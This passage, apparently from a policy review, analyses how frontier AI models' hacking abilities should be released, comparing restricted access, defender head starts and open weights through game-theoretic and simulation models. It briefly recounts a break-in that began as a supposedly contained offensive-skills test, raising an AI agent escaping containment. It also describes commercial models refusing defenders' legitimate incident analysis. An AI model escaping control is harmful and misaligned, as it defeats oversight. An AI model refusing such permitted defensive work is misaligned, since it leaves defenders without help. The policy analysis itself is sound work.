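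Exclusion affects these defenders differently. A hospital mostly runs software that other companies maintain, so it gains more from its suppliers having access to Mythos than from having access itself. Its main difficulty is installing the fixes. But it may also run old programs that a former employee wrote, and no supplier will scan those.

Lindner expects smaller companies to struggle most against AI-assisted attacks. Even when they qualify for access, they may have nobody with time to check the findings. Strict rules can also exclude skilled small firms, such as a security company too new to qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access.

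Volunteer maintainers can now apply for some access as individuals. Many already receive more findings than they can handle, so another search tool may help them less than a tested patch would. Some contribute under a pseudonym and would have to give up that privacy if access required an identity check.

Access for defenders outside the United States also depends on American policy. The June suspension showed that the US government can take a model away from them without warning. An open-weight model avoids that risk, and a defender can run it without sending confidential code to a foreign company. AISI counts both advantages among the benefits of open weights.

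Commey is mainly concerned that restriction may delay these defenders for longer than it delays capable attackers. A state agency or criminal group may steal a model, buy someone else's login or distil a hosted model. A hospital can't lawfully steal a model or buy a login, and it has no staff to distil one. But casual attackers also lack good alternatives, so a restriction can hold them back even if it does nothing against a state.

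### Four positions on access

In April, Anthropic took the position that developers should **restrict models to buy time**, and US officials made a similar argument in June. The main advantage is that a developer can release a restricted model later but cannot recall an open-weight one. Repairs to shared software also protect people who never had access to the model. Commey objects that the delay may fall on the wrong people, and notes that two equally capable models can warrant different policies if attackers have a substitute for only one of them. Supporters can reply that casual attackers remain shut out, and that even five months is enough to repair a browser that updates itself. That reply is much weaker for software whose owners take years to update it.

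OpenAI favours **widening verified access quickly**. A larger group can examine more kinds of software, including local programs that a few big companies would never see. Lindner objects that each new member makes a leak more likely. OpenAI's tiers partly address this risk, because a stolen low-tier account still has safeguards and the company can close it. But the Mythos leak lasted at least two weeks, and closing accounts helps only if the developer notices the intruder. Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach, and the two companies now disagree more about who should qualify for the top tiers than about the principle.

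Several sources give reasons for releasing models openly. Moonshot argues that capability should spread gradually and that open models help defenders, for example by letting them check old code that rarely gets a security review. Meta has defended its open Llama models mainly on grounds of cost, customisation and control over data, and acknowledges that their wide use also benefits Meta. Commey adds that if a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding one does not limit that state and may deprive defenders of a useful tool.

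AISI objects that releasing a capable open-weight model creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Zhang adds that attackers need to succeed only once, while defenders must guard against every route. Moonshot replies that it doesn't want open-weight models to advance the limits of hacking ability, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

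The effect of an open-weight release on misuse should be measured against the best model already available for download, rather than against closed models, whose safeguards block many attackers. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model at the level of Mythos 5, so its release probably gave some attackers a new ability. Releasing a second model of the same strength would add much less.

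Zhuo and colleagues consider attacks by AI agents inevitable and want defenders to study them in advance. Companies similarly hire penetration testers because a test attack can reveal which flaws an intruder would use. The researchers propose tests that cover every stage of an attack, and agents trained specifically to find flaws in real software. These agents would operate only in audited cyber ranges, and developers would use the findings to train separate agents only for defence.

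The Hugging Face break-in shows the danger of this plan, because it began as a supposedly contained test of offensive skills. Zhuo and colleagues would address such risks with strict auditing, which OpenAI lacked at the time. They could also point to Moonshot, whose model became good at hacking without any deliberate effort to teach it. Developers who avoid offensive training may therefore still produce models with offensive skills, and know less about those skills. That is a good argument for testing models' offensive skills, but a weaker one for training agents to be better at attacking, since a stronger agent would also do more damage if it escaped or was stolen.

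## Formal models of giving defenders a head start

Each of these positions depends on how quickly defenders can use a model and how soon attackers can get an equivalent. The economists Arora, Telang and Xu studied a similar question in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), which analyzes how long a coordinator such as CERT/CC should keep a flaw secret while the software company writes a patch. Two papers from July 2026 extend this approach to the release of AI models.

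### A deadline for the software company

In the 2008 model, the coordinator sets a protected period, and the company then decides when to release its patch. The company usually takes longer than would be best for society. For illustration, suppose that writing a patch in $t$ weeks costs $160/t$, because rushing is expensive, and each week without a patch costs customers 10. The total cost is lowest at four weeks, when it is 80. If the company bears only a quarter of its customers' losses, it minimizes its own costs by taking eight weeks, which raises the total to 100. A four-week deadline can lead the company to release the patch sooner, because attacks increase once the flaw is public, making delay more expensive for the company.

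Arora and colleagues conclude that the coordinator should shorten the protected period to hurry the company. They also show that more time doesn't always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off the vulnerable feature, the coordinator can shorten the period further. This sometimes raises the total cost, however, because it harms users who can't protect themselves that way.

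According to Landolt and colleagues, a protected period helps only if attackers don't already know the flaw, the company patches it before they find it, and users have time to install the patch before attackers turn it into an exploit. AI makes all three conditions less likely to hold. The researchers therefore study a different kind of head start, a period in which defenders have a better AI model than attackers do.

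### A race between users of the same AI model

Landolt and colleagues describe the release as a game in which an AI developer moves first by choosing a window, the number of weeks during which only defenders have its new model. A window of zero is a public release. The developer can also impose an embargo, which withholds the model from both sides. Until the window closes, the attacker uses the previous model.

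The defender and the attacker then each take one action per week, for up to 48 weeks. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker can either find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and derive an exploit from it. Shipping always succeeds, but every other action succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model. A side that fails can try again the next week.

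An attacker with a working exploit can use it every week, and the harm is proportional to the share of systems without the patch. That share falls steadily to zero over the nine weeks after the patch ships. The researchers work backwards from the last week to find each side's best strategy, then look for the window that best balances the harm against what the developer loses by delaying.

If a step succeeds with probability $p$ each week, it takes $1/p$ weeks on average. With Mythos Preview, the attacker has a 31% chance of finding a given flaw each week and a 26% chance of writing the exploit, so the average time to a working exploit is

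$$\frac{1}{0.31}+\frac{1}{0.26}\approx 7.1\text{ weeks}$$

The defender has the same chance of finding the flaw, a 31% chance of writing a patch and a 37% chance of testing it successfully. With one more week for shipping, the average is

$$\frac{1}{0.31}+\frac{1}{0.31}+\frac{1}{0.37}+1\approx 10.2\text{ weeks}$$

The table repeats the calculation for a single flaw with each of the five AI models in the study, and for a head start.

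| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Weeks until patch ships | Weeks until exploit works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 34.7 | 39.3 |
| o4-mini | o4-mini | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.0 | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.2 | 11.7 |

When both sides move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the defender saves three weeks and the attacker saves more than four and a half. Keeping the attacker on Opus 4.6 puts the defender ahead again.

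Suppose every step takes exactly its average time and the attacker doesn't use the patch to write an exploit. With equal access, the attacker has three weeks before the patch ships and then nine weeks in which the number of open systems shrinks. This does as much harm as 7.6 weeks with every system open. With the head start, the exploit is ready a week and a half after the patch, and the harm falls to the equivalent of about 3.1 such weeks.

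Luck can still change who wins any one race, which probably explains why the full game doesn't favour the oldest models even though the defender is ahead on average. With GPT-4o, an unlucky defender can leave a flaw open for most of the year.

In the full game, the attack frequency, which measures how often the attacker uses an exploit, rises from 0.27 to 0.34 as both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. The defender's welfare, a negative number that mostly reflects harm, barely improves, from −13.79 to −13.22. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, in which both sides improve but neither gets ahead. If the defender has Mythos Preview while the attacker stays on Opus 4.6, the attack frequency falls to 0.26 and the defender's welfare rises to −9.47. The best head start is 24 weeks, which achieves most of that gain.

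Defenders could also get ahead by repairing flaws faster. If they needed only one week to write a patch and one to test it, they would ship it after about 6.2 weeks, before an attacker with the same AI model had an exploit. Landolt and colleagues similarly find that the speed of writing and testing patches affects harm more than any of the attacker's skills does.

### How firm the 168 days are

The best length for the window depends heavily on the set-up. It is 24 weeks in a game with two flaws but 12 weeks with one. The best length also depends on what delay costs the developer, for which no public data exist. The researchers tried a range of costs and chose one at which the best window was neither zero nor the maximum. Early access for defenders beat a public release throughout that range, so this conclusion is more certain than the exact length of the window.

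They also tested how uncertainty in the success rates affects the best choice in the game with one flaw, drawing 150 sets of rates for each step from one AI model to the next. Early access was the best choice in 80% of draws for the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and in 95% for the step to Mythos Preview. The draws varied only the rates and kept the rules of the game fixed, so these percentages are not the chance that early access is right in reality.

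Five copies of GPT-5.1, each playing a different kind of security expert, estimated these weekly rates from benchmark results. Copies of one AI model may make the same mistakes, so the spread of their answers probably understates the uncertainty. Some estimates also look too low. The panel gave an attacker with Mythos Preview a 29% weekly chance of turning a patch into an exploit, which would take about three and a half weeks on average, whereas researchers had working PaperCut exploits within a day of disclosure.

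Patches also spread faster in the game than in the industry data behind it. The mean repair time in the data is 63 days, but in the game every system has the patch by day 63, so the mean is only about 32 days. For the game to match the data, the last systems would have to get the patch on day 126. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, cite evidence that a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of an organisation's machines. Slower installation gives attackers more time to study the patch, and a head start in writing patches does not shorten that time.

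The game also allows only one action a week, which poorly describes a fleet that examines thousands of files at once. It doesn't account for many attackers either. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, the number of attackers who target a flaw can grow for as long as it stays unpatched. If that number doubled every week, four weeks of exposure would produce five times as many attacks as two weeks. A few weeks' lead would then be worth more than Landolt and colleagues estimate.

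The most important simplification is that the attacker can't get a better AI model before the window closes. In reality, GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview after about 16 days, although a comparable open-weight model took more than 168 days. The game also assumes that the attacker gets the model's full abilities once the window closes, but Fable 5's classifiers blocked most security work.

### When attackers can find a substitute

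Commey drops the assumption that attackers have to wait. In Commey's model, sophisticated attackers and excluded defenders both search for a substitute for the restricted AI model, and each group finds one at its own rate. A group's chance of success is the same on every day of its search, so a rate of 0.95 per year means an average wait of a little over a year.

A restriction then gives sophisticated attackers an access advantage if and only if they obtain substitutes faster than defenders do. In Commey's baseline, attackers obtain them at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70, so defenders wait an average of about 17 months. Attackers therefore get the capability sooner on average, though defenders may get it first in a particular case.

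This result nearly restates the assumption, and Commey acknowledges that it is elementary. It is useful because it identifies what someone would have to measure before saying that a restriction gives defenders more time. It doesn't show that the developer should release the model, since release also helps people who would never have found a substitute.

An immediate release raises each group's chance of having the capability a year later by $e^{-\lambda}$, the chance that the group would otherwise still lack a substitute, where $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which it obtains one. The increase is 39 percentage points for sophisticated attackers, 50 for excluded defenders and almost 100 for casual attackers who have no other way to get the capability. Defenders gain more than sophisticated attackers but less than casual ones, so whether release is worthwhile depends on how much harm the casual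 attackers would do.

Commey also considers a window in which selected defenders get the model first. It protects them only if they deploy their defences before attackers find a substitute and before the developer releases the model publicly. If defenders deploy at a yearly rate $m$, attackers find substitutes at a rate $s$, and the window lasts $t$ years, the chance of success is

$$\frac{m}{m+s}\left(1-e^{-(m+s)t}\right)$$

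The fraction is the chance that deployment comes before substitution, and the part in brackets is the chance that at least one of them happens within the window. With $m=2.5$, $s=0.95$ and a one-year window, the result is

$$\frac{2.5}{3.45}\left(1-e^{-3.45}\right)\approx 70\%$$

With slow defenders ($m=0.5$) and resourceful attackers ($s=4$), it is only about 11%. The table adds two other cases and two other windows.

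| Average deployment time | Average time to a substitute | Six-month window | One-year window | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 13 months | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| 5 months | 6 months | 50% | 55% | 56% |
| 24 months | 13 months | 18% | 26% | 34% |
| 24 months | 3 months | 10% | 11% | 11% |

In the last row, even withholding the model forever leaves defenders with a one-in-nine chance of deploying before attackers find a substitute. Helping those defenders deploy in five months would raise the one-year figure from 11% to about 38%.

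The assumption that a substitute is equally likely to turn up on any day fits theft better than open-weight releases. A new open-weight model becomes available to everyone at once, usually some months after the restricted one. If a substitute always arrives after exactly six months and defenders need five months on average, defenders have a 71% chance of deploying first, compared with 56% if the attackers' wait is random with a six-month average. For open-weight releases, the formula may therefore underestimate the benefit of a head start. It may also overestimate the attackers' advantage over excluded defenders, who can download the same model.

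Which models count as substitutes depends on the task. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models on 95 known flaws that AI had originally discovered. The best model found 65 in four passes, all ten together found 84, and three inexpensive models found 70 in a combined twelve passes costing $66. An earlier test, *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), used six flaws associated with Mythos and gave each model three attempts per flaw. GPT-5.5 succeeded in five of 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in one and the open-weight Kimi K2 in none. The tests used different flaws and models, so the higher success rate in *HoF-Bench* may not be entirely due to progress. An attacker could already have a substitute for finding many flaws but still lack one for finding the hardest, and a single value of $s$ can't represent both cases.

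### Which policy wins in Commey's simulation

Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by open weights, immediate open weights with safeguards, and immediate open weights with few restrictions. The comparison covers 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, such as the amount of casual misuse and the benefit of wider access. Two more sets of combinations use narrower and wider ranges for the same inputs.

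| Policy | Share of combinations it wins, main ranges |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defenders first, then open weights | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares are not probabilities, because nobody knows how likely each combination is. Controlled access wins 7.7% of the combinations with the narrower ranges and 32.3% with the wider ones. Its share is 31.5% when the benefits of wider access are in the lowest quarter of their range, and 6.5% when they are in the highest. Someone who expects large benefits from open models will therefore get a result that favours openness.

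At Commey's baseline, a defenders-first window of 1.72 years performs best, with safeguarded open weights close behind. That window is more than three times as long as the one in Landolt and colleagues' two-flaw game. Commey warns against treating it as a recommendation, since the inputs are illustrative and the simulation allowed no window longer than two years. In both models a head start can help, but neither paper has the data to determine how long it should last.

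### If both sides keep investing

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, reach a different conclusion about equal access. They ask how many zero-days an attacker gets when both sides put more effort into finding flaws. If a program has $N$ flaws, the attacker has enough capacity to find $A$ of them and the defender $D$, the expected number is

$$\min(N,A)\times\frac{N-\min(N,D)}{N}$$

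The attacker's expected number of zero-days is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the chance that the defender has missed any given one. In a program with ten flaws, the attacker expects 1.6 zero-days if each side finds two flaws, 2.5 if each finds five, 1.6 again if each finds eight, and none if each finds all ten. If both sides find more flaws at the same rate, the attacker therefore benefits at first and the defender benefits later.

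A head start also helps the defender in this model. If the defender goes from finding two flaws to finding five while the attacker doesn't improve, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker finds falls from 1.6 to 1. But if both sides can already find most of the flaws, giving both a better AI model at the same time also favours the defender.

The two results differ because Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it. They leave out the weeks of writing, testing and installing patches that give the attacker an advantage in Landolt and colleagues' game. They also assume developers add no new flaws during the period. The later phase of their model, which favors the defender, is therefore most plausible for software that updates itself and gains few new flaws.

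Garfinkel and Dafoe assume at first that the attacker and defender find flaws independently. They add that automated tools might lead both sides to find more of the same flaws, which would help the defender. For example, if each side finds five of the ten flaws and four are the same, the attacker has one zero-day instead of the 2.5 expected if discoveries were independent.

*PROBE* (2026) suggests that AI models tend to find the same bugs. When GPT-5.6 Luna found a bug in all nine of its runs, another model found it 87% of the time, compared with 5% for bugs Luna never found. Luna's findings overlapped much less with the bugs people had identified. Defenders' agents may therefore be good at finding what attackers' agents would find, but miss more of what a skilled human attacker would find.

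### Measurements that would decide between the policies

The models disagree mainly about a few quantities that researchers could measure.

| Quantity | What it would favour | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' time to a substitute | A long time favours restriction | Open-weight models follow within months, but theft and resale are harder to observe |
| Selected defenders' time from access to installed protection | A short time favours a defenders-first window | Maintainers' patch rates are partly public, installation mostly is not |
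| Excluded defenders' time to a substitute | A long time favours wider access | No systematic measurement |
| Harm from attackers whom only a public release would enable | Great harm favours restriction | No systematic measurement |
| Defensive work that safeguards block | A large amount favours trusted access or open weights | Individual cases |

Commey describes one such case, the response to the Hugging Face break-in. The company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the logs contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves. Counting such refusals and measuring how long defenders wait for an exception would show how common this problem is.

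The second quantity matters most for a defenders-first window. Mosk (2026) measured part of it in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* by comparing 13 large American organisations that joined Project Glasswing early with Chinese and Russian technology firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. The Glasswing members more than doubled their disclosures relative to the excluded firms, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. This suggests large companies can handle many more findings in their own code, unlike many volunteer maintainers.

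The share of the members' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, from a starting level of 1.4%, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. Doubling the disclosures would by itself have halved the share to 0.7%, so the increase in disclosures could account for most of the fall. Mosk interprets the result as a sign that defenders found flaws that attackers had not yet found. That is plausible, but Landolt and colleagues' game predicts a fall in attacks, which this result does not show.

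The result is more reassuring about the danger of publishing patches, because Mosk found no sign that attackers exploited more flaws even though they had many more fixes to study. The comparison is limited because Anthropic chose the members, Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules, and some attacks may come to light later. Mosk also observes when a company releases a fix but not when its customers install it. Installation dates for the same firms would show whether early access protected customers before attackers had an equivalent model.
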